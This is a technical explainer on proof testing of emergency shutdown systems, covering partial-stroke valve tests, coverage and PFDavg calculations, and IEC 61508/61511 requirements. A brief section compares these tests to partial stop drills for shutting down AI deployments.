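# Partial tests of emergency stops: proof-test coverage, partial-stroke valve testing and AI shutdown drills

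## Shutdown systems, hidden failures and the need to test

An emergency shutdown system brings a dangerous process to a safe state when the ordinary controls can no longer manage it. Chemical plants, refineries and offshore platforms depend on these systems, but years can pass without one having to act, so operators test them in the meantime. The most thorough test is to actually stop the plant, which costs money and has its own dangers. Engineers therefore often settle for a partial test, in which they operate only some of the equipment or move it only part of the way, and then calculate how confident they can be in the result. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar choice when they prepare for an order to switch a system off, because they can rehearse the shutdown on everything they run or on only part of it.

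### The shutdown loop

For example, a pipeline might feed a vessel whose pressure must stay below a limit. A transmitter sends pressure readings to a logic solver, a small computer reserved for safety functions. When a reading passes the limit, the logic solver cuts the current to a solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve that controls the air or hydraulic fluid holding the pipeline's main valve open. The fluid drains out of the actuator, the mechanism that moves the main valve, and a spring closes the valve, which stops flow into the vessel.

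Plants differ in the details, but *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, shows essentially this chain, with two transmitters instead of one. Engineers call the whole installation a safety instrumented system. Apart from duplicated parts such as the transmitters, every link has to work. For example, a working valve is no use if the solenoid sticks and keeps the fluid in.

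A demand is a real event in which the shutdown system has to act. Some failures come to light long before one. If the coil of the solenoid burns out, the fluid drains, the valve closes and the plant stops for no good reason, which is expensive but safe, and everybody notices. In HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for the inspectors of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, these are "safe failures", as opposed to dangerous ones, which may keep the system from working when it has to. Automatic self-checks catch some of the dangerous failures too, for instance a transmitter whose signal has gone dead. What remains is the hidden dangerous failure, a fault that would stop the shutdown from working and that nobody notices until a test or a demand. (The standards' term is "dangerous undetected".)

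Failures are especially hard to detect in the valve. A transmitter's reading changes all day, and operators can compare it with that of a neighbouring transmitter. A shutdown valve normally stays open, so one that has seized open looks the same as a healthy one. Rausand and Lundteigen consider it almost impossible for diagnostics to reveal failures in this state, so a fault can go unnoticed until somebody closes the valve fully or the plant needs it closed.

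### From a failure rate to a probability

The calculation starts from a failure rate, the number of failures per device per year of service. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, give the example of 750 devices used in the same conditions for ten years, or 7,500 device-years. The devices failed 52 times, and 14 of those failures were dangerous, so the dangerous failure rate is 14 divided by 7,500, or about 0.0019 a year. Green and Bell accept this simple division only when there are more than ten failures, and otherwise use statistical methods. The usual calculations also assume that the rate is constant. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* points out that this holds only if the operator replaces parts before they begin to wear out.

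A proof test is a periodic test meant to find hidden dangerous failures so they can be repaired. *Proof testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green, 2016) describes two sensors arranged so that either one can trigger the shutdown. If one is dead, the other still triggers the shutdown, so a test that checks only whether the plant trips will pass. A proof test therefore has to check each sensor separately.

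Now take a valve with a hidden dangerous failure rate, λ, of 0.02 a year, which means that among fifty such valves about one a year fails unnoticed. The operator tests it every four years (the interval, T) and repairs whatever is wrong. Just after a test, the chance that the valve is in a failed state is zero. A year later it is about 0.02, after two years about 0.04, and just before the next test about 0.08. The test brings it back to zero and the climb starts again, so that a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. Since a demand can arrive at any point in the cycle, the useful figure is the average height of a tooth, which is half its peak:

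PFDavg ≈ λT/2 = 0.02 × 4 / 2 = 0.04

PFDavg, the average probability of failure on demand, is the chance that the shutdown fails when it is needed, averaged over time. Green and Bell derive the formula differently, reasoning that a fault arises, on average, halfway through the interval and so goes undiscovered for T/2. The result is approximate because the true probability after t years, 1 − e^(−λt), does not rise in a perfectly straight line. For this valve the exact average is 0.039. Green and Bell use the straight-line approximation while λT is below 0.1.

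So the valve would fail to close on about one demand in 25. If demands come once in ten years, the valve would fail to stop an event about once in 250 years. These figures cover only the valve. For a whole loop, Green adds up the figures for the sensors, the logic and the final elements (the valve and the parts that drive it).

Engineers sort the totals into four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands for systems that rarely have to act are as follows:

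| Level | PFDavg | Fails about one demand in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

At 0.04 the valve falls in the SIL 1 band. The operator would have to test it more than once a year to bring it into the SIL 2 band without buying a better valve. Green and Bell show that test frequency also affects the SIL of a complete loop, using an example with 1.6 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. With yearly tests, the loop has a PFDavg of 0.007 and fits SIL 2, but testing the same equipment every other year raises the PFDavg to 0.014 and drops the loop to SIL 1.

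PFDavg covers only random hardware failures. To claim a SIL, a system must also meet separate requirements on its architecture and on systematic faults, such as design errors. The formula also assumes a full test, one that reveals every hidden dangerous failure. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, this means that test conditions are identical to those of a demand, the test itself introduces no new faults, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though realistic enough in some cases. Fire detectors are an exception because, as Lundteigen and Rausand note, hardly anyone would want to start a fire on an offshore platform to test them.

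### The two standards and whom they bind

Most of this vocabulary comes from two standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry. A major objective of its second edition, now in force, is to help committees write standards for their own sectors (IEC, 2010). IEC 61511 is the version for the process industry, which includes chemicals, oil and gas. According to The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61511?*, the standard is for people who specify, supply, install, operate and maintain shutdown functions on process plants, and only the first of its three main parts contains requirements; the other two are guidance. Component makers mostly work to IEC 61508, and plant designers either choose components that comply with it or justify their choice by a record of prior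 use.

Neither standard is a law, but regulators give them legal force indirectly. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants with highly hazardous chemicals to inspect and test their equipment according to "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". Employers choose which published practice to follow. *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2016) sets out the enforcement policy for OSHA's regional offices. Under this policy, departing from an applicable "shall" clause in the chosen practice, but not a "should" clause, is presumed to be a violation, and the employer may try to rebut that presumption. Employers must test as often as the manufacturer's recommendations and good practice require, and more often if experience with the equipment calls for it.

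OSHA (2000) applied this approach to shutdown systems when it accepted S84.01, an American standard for these systems, as a way for employers to comply if they also met the agency's other rules. The trade report *OSHA endorses ISA 84 standards for use in process* says the agency later gave the same recognition to a modified American edition of IEC 61511.

British practice is much the same. HSE treats IEC 61511 and IEC 61508 as "relevant good practice" and tells its inspectors to check proof testing against them. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, which deals with the safety reports of major-hazard sites, an assessor may accept an equivalent standard, in certain cases the company's own. An operator in either country can therefore depart from IEC 61511, but then has to show that its own approach is also good practice.

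The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the standard's third edition. One of the changes listed in IEC (2026) clarifies the scope with regard to artificial intelligence, as a class of software technology, and limits the related requirements to the analysis of hazards and risks. The IEC's summary of the changes contains nothing about how to test the shutdown of an AI system.

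### Why operators test only in part

Sensors are comparatively easy to test on a running plant. Where there are two, a technician can take one out of service while the other keeps measuring. Valves are harder to test because their safety function is to interrupt production, so a complete test interrupts it too.

Green gives example costs for a test that takes five hours and requires the operator to shut down and decontaminate the unit. Eight hours of lost production at £10,000 an hour come to £80,000, while labour, test equipment and transport together add about £1,200. Nearly all of the cost comes from stopping production, so cheaper technicians or better instruments would hardly reduce it.

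Besides cost, operators have serious safety reasons to limit full tests. Shutting down a plant and restarting it always adds some risk, as Rausand and Lundteigen note, so testing the emergency stop very often may create some of the danger it is meant to control. HSE found other obstacles during its inspections. Some tests would expose workers to high pressure or toxic material, and others would destroy the part being tested, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions.

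The usual compromise for valves is the partial-stroke test, in which an operator or automatic device moves the open valve about 15 to 20% of the way towards closed and then back. This should be far enough to show whether the valve is stuck without disturbing the process. The test cannot show whether the valve would close fully or seal. Reliability engineers express such limits as coverage, the share of the hidden dangerous failure rate that a test can reveal. In their calculations, they assume the remaining failures stay undetected until a full test.

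Rausand and Lundteigen describe two uses for partial-stroke testing. A plant can add partial-stroke tests and keep its old schedule of full tests, which lowers PFDavg. Or it can add them and run full tests less often, which saves money while keeping PFDavg the same. If a plant overestimates the coverage of its partial tests but has kept its old schedule, it just gains less safety than it thought. If it has also lengthened the interval between full tests, it may be less safe than it was before it introduced partial tests.

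### Stopping an AI deployment

A deployment is an AI model in service. Copies of the trained model run on many servers, often in more than one data centre, and other software passes requests to them and returns the answers. Some requests come from people typing questions, and others come from agents, programs in which the model works through a long task step by step and uses tools such as a web browser or a company's database. A stop order is an instruction from a regulator or the company's management to halt the deployment within a set time. To comply, the company must refuse new requests, end tasks already under way, and prevent the automatic systems that replace failed servers from restarting the model. It may have to act at several places, from the model's servers to an agent's access to its tools.

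A company can rehearse such an order in a stop drill, a live exercise in which it carries out the stop on all or part of a running deployment. Its reasons for stopping only part resemble a plant manager's. A full drill cuts off every customer, including businesses that have built their own products on the model. An agent that halts in the middle of a task may leave a payment recorded in one system and missing from another. Bringing everything back at once is also risky. A company is more comfortable stopping one data centre, 5% of the traffic, or a group of customers who have agreed to it. The fraction stopped is the drill's deployment share. Like the 15 or 20% of a valve's travel in a partial-stroke test, it does not measure coverage.

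Suppose a company runs a shutdown drill on 5% of its traffic and reports that everything it meant to stop did stop on time. Before the drill, the regulator estimated that an order to stop the whole deployment would fail one time in 25. The regulator now has to decide how much the result should lower that estimate, if at all, and how long the company may wait before it must run a drill that stops everything.

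## How a partial test is credited in a reliability calculation

Process engineers face the regulator's problem whenever they add partial-stroke tests to a shutdown valve. The valve in the earlier example has 0.02 hidden dangerous failures a year and gets a full test every four years, so its PFDavg is 0.04, or one failure in 25 demands. If the operator also starts moving it a fifth of the way towards closed every three months, the PFDavg should fall by an amount that depends on which failures that small movement can reveal.

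### Splitting the failure rate

Engineers begin by dividing λ, the hidden dangerous failure rate, into the rate of failures that a partial stroke can reveal, such as a seized valve, and the rate of those that it cannot, such as a damaged seat that lets fluid leak past the closed valve. Rausand and Lundteigen write the two rates as λr (revealed) and λnr (not revealed) and define coverage as

C = λr / (λr + λnr) = λr / λ

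So λr = Cλ and λnr = (1 − C)λ. With a coverage of 0.6, the example valve has 0.012 failures a year that the partial test can reveal and 0.008 a year that it cannot. The 0.6 is an assumption, but not an unusual one. *Safety*, an article on the trade site Automation.com, gives 65% for a partial stroke and 90% for a full stroke as examples of what a manufacturer might claim. Such figures are based on failure records and much judgement.

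A stroke over 20% of the travel can have a coverage as high as 60% because a seized valve will not move at all.

Rausand and Lundteigen also mention reading the figure as the probability that a test detects a hidden dangerous failure when there is one. They set the difference aside, but it matters a great deal once an operator repeats the test. Suppose each partial test had an independent 60% chance of catching any fault. The June or September test would probably catch a fault that the March test missed. The valve's PFDavg would then be about 0.006, even if nobody ever ran a full test.

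The usual calculation gives a partial test much less credit. It assumes that every partial test reveals the same 60% of failures and misses the other 40%, so a fault that escapes in March also escapes in June and at every later partial test. This is sensible for valves, because a stroke over a fifth of the travel will not expose a leaking seat, however many times the operator repeats it.

### The formula

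Rausand and Lundteigen derive the formula by treating the valve as two imaginary components, both of which have to work. One has the failures that the partial test can reveal, and the other has the rest. The probability that each component has failed follows the saw-tooth pattern of an ordinary tested component, with an average of half the product of the failure rate and the test interval.

The failures that the partial test can reveal arise at a rate of Cλ and stay hidden for at most Tp, the interval between partial tests. Their average contribution is therefore CλTp/2. The others arise at a rate of (1 − C)λ and can stay hidden for the whole of Tf, the interval between full tests, which gives (1 − C)λTf/2. Adding the two gives

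PFDavg ≈ CλTp/2 + (1 − C)λTf/2

For the example valve, with Tp at a quarter of a year and Tf at four years, this comes to

PFDavg ≈ 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.25/2 + 0.4 × 0.02 × 4/2 = 0.0015 + 0.016 = 0.0175

Simple addition double-counts the rare times when the valve has both kinds of fault, but here that changes the result by only about 0.00002. The formula also gives the expected results at the extremes. When C is 0, the partial test has no effect and the result returns to 0.04. When C is 1, each partial test is as good as a full one and the result is 0.0025.

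The partial tests cut the PFDavg by more than half, and the valve now fails on about one demand in 57. If demands come once in ten years, it would fail to stop an event about once in 570 years, compared with once in 250 years without the partial tests. It is still in the SIL 1 band. The partial test can reveal 60% of the valve's hidden dangerous failures, and the 40% it misses now account for more than nine tenths of the PFDavg.

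HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* applies the same method to a similar valve, listing each type of failure separately. The solenoid fails to vent 0.005 times a year and the valve sticks open 0.004 times a year, and a partial stroke reveals both. It does not reveal a valve that closes incompletely or leaks (0.001 a year) or "other unknown failures" (0.006 a year). With a full test every four years, the PFDavg is 0.032, and adding partial tests every three months reduces it to 0.015. HSE warns that the figures are only illustrative and should not be used.

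The unknown failures are the largest item in HSE's list, and HSE assumes that the partial test misses all of them. If an analyst assumed instead that the test detects all of them, the coverage would rise from 0.56 to 0.94 and the calculated PFDavg for the same valve would be about 0.004, well inside SIL 2.

A test also deserves credit only if somebody repairs the faults it finds. The fuller formula, which Rausand and Lundteigen adapt from IEC 61508-6, adds the mean repair time to each half-interval. A one-day repair adds only about 0.00005 to the example valve's PFDavg. But repairing a seized valve may mean stopping the plant, which the operator wanted to avoid. If the operator kept the plant running for six months after each failed partial test, with no other protection in place, the delay would raise the PFDavg from 0.0175 to 0.0235.

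### What more frequent partial tests can achieve

The operator could try to improve on 0.0175 by running the partial test more often, since it costs little and does not interrupt production. With a full test every four years and a coverage of 0.6, the results are as follows:

| Partial test | Failures it can reveal | Failures it cannot reveal | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.04 |
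| Every year | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Every 3 months | 0.0015 | 0.016 | 0.0175 |
| Every month | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 0.0165 |
| Every week | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.0161 |

One partial test a year achieves most of the reduction in PFDavg that partial tests can provide. Going from quarterly to weekly tests requires thirteen times as many tests but lowers the PFDavg by less than a tenth. However frequent the partial tests are, the PFDavg cannot fall below 0.016, because the second half of the formula does not include the interval between them. In HSE's own valve example, a partial test every hour would still leave a PFDavg of 0.014.

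HSE calls the partial stroke a proof test because a fault can go undiscovered for much longer than it takes to repair. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls it a diagnostic, the category for automatic self-checks that catch faults quickly. The label makes little difference to the example valve's PFDavg. Even if the operator discovered and repaired every fault the partial test can detect immediately, PFDavg would fall by only 0.0015, the amount those faults contribute.

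To reach SIL 2, the valve needs a PFDavg below 0.01. At the present test intervals, the PFDavg is 0.04 − 0.0375C, so the coverage C must exceed 0.8. If the coverage is below 0.75, the valve cannot reach SIL 2 without more frequent full tests, even if partial tests are continuous. If the coverage stays at 0.6, the operator has to run the full test about every 2.1 years, nearly twice as often as now. The operator therefore needs either a partial test that reveals failures the present one misses or more of the full tests it hoped to avoid.

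A second valve in the same pipe is another option, since either valve could then stop the flow. The flow would continue only if both failed together, which is much less likely unless one cause disables both, such as dirt in the fluid or a mistake a technician repeats on each. Engineers write the share of failures with a common cause as β. If β is 0.1, Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for two valves gives a PFDavg of about 0.002, which is well within SIL 2. Only 0.0003 of that comes from separate failures that coincide. The rest comes from common-cause failures and is a tenth of the single valve's 0.0175, so most of the remaining PFDavg still comes from failures that the partial test cannot reveal.

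Control Global's *SIS* (2018) gives a rule for when the untested failures begin to dominate. In the notation used here, they contribute at least half of the PFDavg once

Tf ≥ Tp × C/(1 − C)

The threshold for the example valve is four and a half months, a tenth of the actual interval between full tests. For a yearly test with 90% coverage, the threshold would be nine years.

The same article calls it "bad engineering practice" to use partial tests to make up for poor coverage, because some failure modes still go untested for years even if the calculated SIL is back within limits. This is true of the failures behind the 0.016, but the article undervalues the rest of the improvement. A valve that would have stayed seized for up to four years now stays seized for up to three months, which makes the plant safer even if the other failures go undetected.

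The objection is stronger when the operator uses the improvement to postpone full tests. With quarterly partial tests, the operator could run a full test every 9.6 years and still calculate the original PFDavg of 0.04. If the true coverage were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the actual PFDavg would be 0.059, so the valve would be less reliable than it was without partial tests. With the same mistake but a full test every four years, the PFDavg would be 0.025, still a clear improvement on 0.04.

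### Late and imperfect full tests

An operator might go further and do without full tests altogether. If the example valve has partial tests every three months but no full test for 20 years, the formula gives

PFDavg ≈ 0.0015 + 0.4 × 0.02 × 20/2 = 0.0815

The straight-line approximation slightly overstates the result over so long a period. The exact figure is about 0.077, which is about twice the PFDavg of the same valve with no partial tests and a full test every four years. By the end of that long period, the operator would have carried out about 80 partial tests, and the valve might have passed all of them.

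Long gaps between full tests also make it more likely that a real demand will expose a failure before a test does, which the PFDavg does not show. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than one. For a partially tested valve, the relevant interval is the one between full tests. With a demand every ten years, the product is 0.4 if full tests are four years apart and 2 if they are 20 years apart. If demands arrive at random, they would expose about 18% of the failures that the partial test misses before a full test could find them at the four-year interval. At the 20-year interval they would expose about 57%, so the operator would learn of most of these failures from an emergency in which the valve did not close.

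This calculation still assumes that the full test reveals every failure. Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016), in *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests*, call that assumption overly optimistic for many plants, because realistic test conditions can be impractical or dangerous to create. They use three intervals instead of two. The partial test reveals some failures, the regular full test reveals more, and the rest stay hidden until the device is replaced or overhauled in a workshop to as-new condition. They give one to three years as typical for the regular test, and up to five for petrochemical plants. Replacement or overhaul typically comes after 15 to 20 years, but in the worst case a device may stay in place for the plant's whole life of some 30 to 40 years.

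Suppose the example valve's full test has a coverage of 0.9, and the operator replaces the valve after 20 years. The partial test still reveals 60% of the failures. The full test reveals these and another 30%, and no test reveals the last 10%.

| Failures | Rate a year | Longest time hidden | Contribution to PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partial test can reveal them | 0.012 | 3 months | 0.0015 |
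| Only the full test can reveal them | 0.006 | 4 years | 0.012 |
| No test can reveal them | 0.002 | 20 years | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.02 | | 0.0335 |

The PFDavg is now 0.0335, almost double the 0.0175 calculated with a perfect full test. The tenth of the failures that nobody tests for contributes about 60% of it, so more testing cannot bring the PFDavg below 0.02. If the operator ran the full test every year instead of every four years, the PFDavg would fall to 0.0245. If the operator kept the four-year test but replaced the valve after ten years instead of 20, it would fall to 0.0235. Inspecting the valve's internal parts might also help, if it revealed some of the untested failures.

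The effect also occurs in reliable equipment. Green and Bell calculate it for a component with about 0.0009 hidden dangerous failures a year and an annual test. If the test is perfect, the PFDavg is 0.00044, which is in the SIL 3 band. If the test reveals 90% of the failures and ten years pass before a perfect test, the PFDavg nearly doubles to 0.00083. At 80% it is 0.0012, so the component drops to SIL 2. At 50% it is 0.0024, more than five times the value for a perfect test, although the annual test records would look equally good in all four cases.

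### Just before the full test

PFDavg also smooths over large changes in the valve's condition during each cycle. The failures that only a full test can reveal accumulate for four years, while the quarterly tests keep removing the others. The chance that the valve is in a failed state, just before the partial test or full test at the end of each year, is as follows (with a perfect full test every four years):

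| Time since the last full test | Without partial tests | With partial tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 2 years | 0.04 | 0.019 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.027 |
| 4 years | 0.08 | 0.035 |

Immediately before the full test, the valve's probability of failing on demand would be about 1 in 29, twice its PFDavg of 0.0175. Failures that the partial test cannot reveal account for all but 0.003 of that probability. HSE draws the same curve for its own valve, where the untested failures also account for most of the probability by the end of the fourth year.

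A valve can therefore meet a requirement on average but miss it for long periods. If the example valve had a coverage of 0.8, its PFDavg would be 0.01, at the edge of SIL 2. Its probability of failure on demand would be below 0.01 for roughly the first two years of each cycle and above it for the last two, reaching 0.02 at the end. The SIL bands apply to the average, so the calculation does not identify the second half of the cycle as a problem.

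An imperfect full test does not return the valve's chance of failing on demand to zero, so that chance also rises from one test cycle to the next. With the 0.9 coverage and 20-year life used above, it averages 0.0175 over the first four years and 0.0495 over the last four. On the final day it reaches 0.067, or about 1 in 15.

The average is the right figure if demands are equally likely at any time, but it understates the risk if demands become more common towards the end of a cycle, perhaps because other equipment has also gone four years without maintenance. These calculations also all assume a constant failure rate, which suits random hardware failures much better than design errors or software faults.

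### What the standards require

IEC 61511-1 requires the calculation. Under clause 11.9.2, the calculated probability of failure "shall take into account" both the dangerous failures that diagnostic tests detect and those they do not. Kenexis quotes the clause without naming the edition. It treats a partial stroke as a diagnostic test, so it splits the valve's failure rate into these two parts, again multiplying by C and 1 − C. HSE labels the partial stroke differently but splits the rate in the same way.

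Clause 16.3 contains the rules on proof tests. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes the 2003 edition, which required the operator to set the frequency of proof tests by the PFDavg calculation. The 2016 edition keeps this rule, refers the operator to clause 11.9, and adds that the calculation must be for the system "as installed in the operating environment". The coverage used in the calculation therefore affects how often a full test is needed. If the example valve has a PFDavg target of 0.01, an engineer who enters a coverage of 0.8 can justify a full test every four years, while one who enters 0.6 has to schedule it about every 2.1 years.

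A partial test fits the standard's definition of a proof test. Under the 2016 wording that Green and Bell quote, repairs after a test should make the system as good as new, or as close to that as is practical. This wording does not require any single test to reveal every failure, but it does not justify full credit for a partial test either. HSE has found that calculations typically assume complete coverage, while the actual tests sometimes fall short.

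Clause 16 also requires operators to keep checking the assumptions behind the calculation. They must plan how to respond to faults found in tests, investigate when the system behaves differently from what they expected, and monitor how often demands occur. *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) describes a refinery heater where the demand rate changed. The designers had expected one demand on the shutdown system every 30 years and chose SIL 1. After budget cuts, the refinery cleaned a fuel-gas filter less often, and the heater tripped five times in five years. At that rate it needed SIL 3, even though the operator had proof-tested all the equipment regularly. Grone works for Schneider Electric, which sells safety services, but the arithmetic does not depend on that. PFDavg is a probability per demand, so if demands are 30 times as frequent, the system will fail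 to stop about 30 times as many events, even with the same valve.

The formula has a weaker status than these clauses. IEC (2010) describes Annex B of IEC 61508-6, which contains the general standard's calculation methods, as "an example technique". The simplified formulas in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) have one proof-test interval and no coverage term, so they suit a full test. Gabriel and colleagues base their formulas on a separate equation in Annex B for imperfect tests. IEC 61511-1 requires a calculation that accounts for hidden failures, but an engineer may use another method, such as a Markov model, which tracks step by step whether the valve is working, has failed in a way the partial test can reveal, or has failed in a way only the full test can reveal.

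Neither text had a published successor by early October 2026. The IEC 61511 set on sale still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). The third edition of IEC 61508-6 is further along. It is listed as under development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The planned changes include corrections to the formulas, explanations of when they apply, and a new annex on estimating failure rates from field data with confidence intervals. In the draft circulated for an earlier vote, Annex B is still "informative", meaning guidance and not a requirement, and still includes a worked example of an imperfect proof test (IEC, 2025).

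## What a partial valve stroke reveals and where its coverage figure comes from

The example valve's PFDavg depends heavily on its assumed coverage of 0.6, and Rausand and Lundteigen warn that even a perfect formula cannot make up for an unrealistic coverage figure. To estimate coverage, an engineer has to know which faults would stop the valve from doing its job, how common each one is, and whether a partial stroke would expose it.

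### What a short movement exposes

Kriescher's doctoral thesis at Swansea University, *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes for Emergency Shutdown* (2025), sorts the dangerous failures of shutdown valves into three types: failing to close, closing too slowly, and leaking once closed. Each can have several causes, and a partial stroke exposes some causes much better than others.

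A partial stroke test is best at finding a stuck stem, the shaft that connects the actuator to the ball or gate inside the valve. If dirt or corrosion has seized the stem, the valve does not move at all. Nigri, Delle Site and colleagues write in *Partial Stroke Tests* that regular movement can also dislodge dirt before the valve seizes. The test therefore prevents some failures as well as revealing others.

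A partial stroke reveals a failed solenoid only if the solenoid starts the movement. In one common method, a technician holds a switch that cuts the solenoid's current and releases the switch on seeing the valve begin to close. The movement shows that the solenoid has let the air out. If the technician holds the switch too long, or the solenoid does not reset, the valve closes fully and may shut down the plant. Other plants move the valve with a positioner, an electronic device that sets how far it opens. If the valve also has a separate solenoid for emergencies, a stroke made this way can succeed while that solenoid is stuck.

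Whether a partial stroke reveals a weak spring depends on what the test measures. If the spring has broken, the valve probably won't move. A spring that has only lost some force may still push the valve through the first fifth of its travel but then fail to close it against the full flow. Kriescher considers this unlikely, since designers normally choose an actuator with 1.5 to 2 times the torque the valve needs. But that margin shrinks in service, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, and a technician who only sees the valve move cannot tell how much is left. An industry working group sorts partial-stroke tests into four levels by what they measure, and the lowest level uses no instruments.

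Shutdown valves usually have to close within a set time, because the pressure or liquid level keeps rising until they do. A partial stroke shows whether the valve starts late and how long the first part of its travel takes, but not how long the rest would take.

A partial stroke cannot detect incomplete closure, because a valve that would jam halfway still moves normally through the first fifth of its travel. Even a full-stroke test leaves some doubt, because the technician usually relies on an indicator or switch that follows the stem. If the stem has twisted or sheared, the ball inside may not have turned all the way.

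A partial stroke also misses a leaking seat, because the valve never closes. Finding a leak requires closing the valve and measuring what gets past it, sometimes in a workshop. According to Kriescher, most companies do not measure this leakage on their shutdown valves. So even their full-stroke test, which closes the valve completely, is not a full test in the sense used here.

A leak is not always a dangerous failure, however, because in many emergencies sharply reducing the flow is enough. Kriescher criticises company standards that require a tight seal whether or not the safety function needs one. The same partial stroke on the same valve will have higher coverage on a pipe where a small leak does no harm.

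### Partial tests and automatic diagnostics

Automatic diagnostics check equipment continuously or at short intervals while it does its normal job. Partial tests, usually run weeks or months apart, make the shutdown equipment carry out part of its emergency job. Software can start a partial stroke and record the result, but a fault that appears the day after goes undetected until the next stroke.

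Lundteigen and Rausand also distinguish partial tests from imperfect ones. A partial test misses failures because its planned scope is limited, while an imperfect test misses them because of the conditions on the day or mistakes in carrying it out. A partial stroke can be both, for instance if a technician misreads the position indicator.

Suppliers and consultants often blur the first distinction. Kenexis' *Partial stroke test coverage assignment recommendations* and *Partial Stroke Test for Final Elements*, a post on Emerson Exchange 365, a forum linked to a maker of valve controls, call the coverage of a partial stroke "diagnostic coverage". That term also means the share of all dangerous failures that automatic self-checks catch, which is a different quantity.

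Self-check coverage and partial-stroke coverage are easy to confuse in Nigri and colleagues because both are 60%. Their valves have 4,952 dangerous failures per billion hours. According to the manufacturer, self-checks catch 60% of these, which leaves 1,981 hidden. The partial stroke then reveals 60% of the hidden failures, or 1,193.

The label also affects how much equipment a plant has to buy. One architectural rule uses the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are safe or caught by diagnostics. Nigri and colleagues count failures found by partial strokes as caught by diagnostics, which raises the fraction from 80% to 92%. By their reading of the rule, a single valve can then meet the architectural requirement for SIL 3, which would otherwise take two.

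The valve would still not meet the PFDavg requirement. With a partial test every three months and a perfect full test every year, its hidden failures give a PFDavg of about 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. Partial strokes do make valves more reliable, and Nigri and colleagues present the higher fraction as proof of this. But a plant that went from two valves to one on this basis would probably lose more reliability than it gained.

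Nigri and colleagues point out that partial strokes also take the valve out of service for a while. Some plants limit the movement with a mechanical stop, and the valve cannot close in an emergency while the stop is in place. Four one-hour tests a year would add about 0.0005 to the PFDavg, which is small beside the example valve's 0.0175 but half the upper limit for SIL 3.

### Analysing the valve part by part

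The most detailed way to estimate coverage is a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, which lists every component, every way it can fail, and the chance that the test would reveal each failure. Kriescher's analysis, for example, includes the spring inside the solenoid. A commercial database implies that this spring breaks 26 times per billion hours. If it breaks, the solenoid does not return to its safe position and the main valve stays open, so the failure is dangerous. A full stroke would reveal it, so all 26 count as revealed. If a test had an even chance of revealing it, 13 would count.

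Kriescher adds up the entries for the whole assembly and gets 1,021 dangerous failures per billion hours and a full-stroke coverage of 82%. The 18% that a full-stroke test misses are all leaks through the closed valve.

He then repeated the calculation with six more sets of failure rates, drawn from other databases, certification reports and the judgement of three chartered engineers. For the small plug that opens and shuts the solenoid's air passage, one set has 1 failure per billion hours and another has 220. The totals for the assembly range from about 500 to 2,200. The full-stroke coverage varies much less, from 71% to 87%, because it is a ratio, and doubling every failure rate would leave it unchanged.

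For a partial stroke, the analyst also has to judge what a short movement shows about the rest of the travel, and errors in that judgement do not cancel out. Kriescher tried two sets of assumptions. In the more generous one, a partial stroke reveals 70% of failures to close, because about 70% of such failures in two sets of plant records were stuck valves. It also reveals 80% of slow closures. The 80% is the sum of 0.5 for reaching the one-fifth point on time and 0.3 because a valve that does so will very probably go on to close. The 0.3 applies only if the valve is within its useful life and passed its last full-stroke test, so part of the coverage credited to the partial stroke depends on the full one. In the more cautious set, a partial stroke reveals half of the failures to close and half of the slow closures.

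The cautious assumptions give a coverage of 36 to 44%, and the generous ones 54 to 80%. Part of this gap comes from Kriescher's method. He passed the failure rates and the chances of revealing them through a fuzzy inference system, a set of if-then rules that work with grades such as "low" and "very high", instead of multiplying them directly. Multiplication would give a coverage of at most 70%, because the inputs assume that a full stroke reveals at most 87% of the failures and a partial stroke at most 80% of those. In some of his earlier designs, the partial stroke scored as well as or better than the full one, which he recognised as impossible.

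Kriescher calls the generous results overly optimistic but suggests that they could let a plant double the intervals between both kinds of test. His example for doubling both is an artificial dataset, made by halving every failure rate in one of the other datasets. For the artificial dataset, the rules gave results up to 22% higher than the direct calculation. An operator would need better evidence before testing half as often.

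### Scoring the test with a checklist

Rausand and Lundteigen set out a shorter method, which they first published in 2008. The analyst studies how the plant carries out the partial stroke and how the test equipment itself can fail. The next steps are to score how far the result can be trusted, judge how much of each failure mode a partial stroke reveals, and estimate how common each mode is. The last step combines the three. Their example uses the following figures, based on an offshore failure database and expert judgement:

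| Failure | Share of hidden dangerous failures | Share a partial stroke reveals | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Starts but does not close fully | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Travels too slowly | 24% | 70% | 0.168 |
| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.648 |

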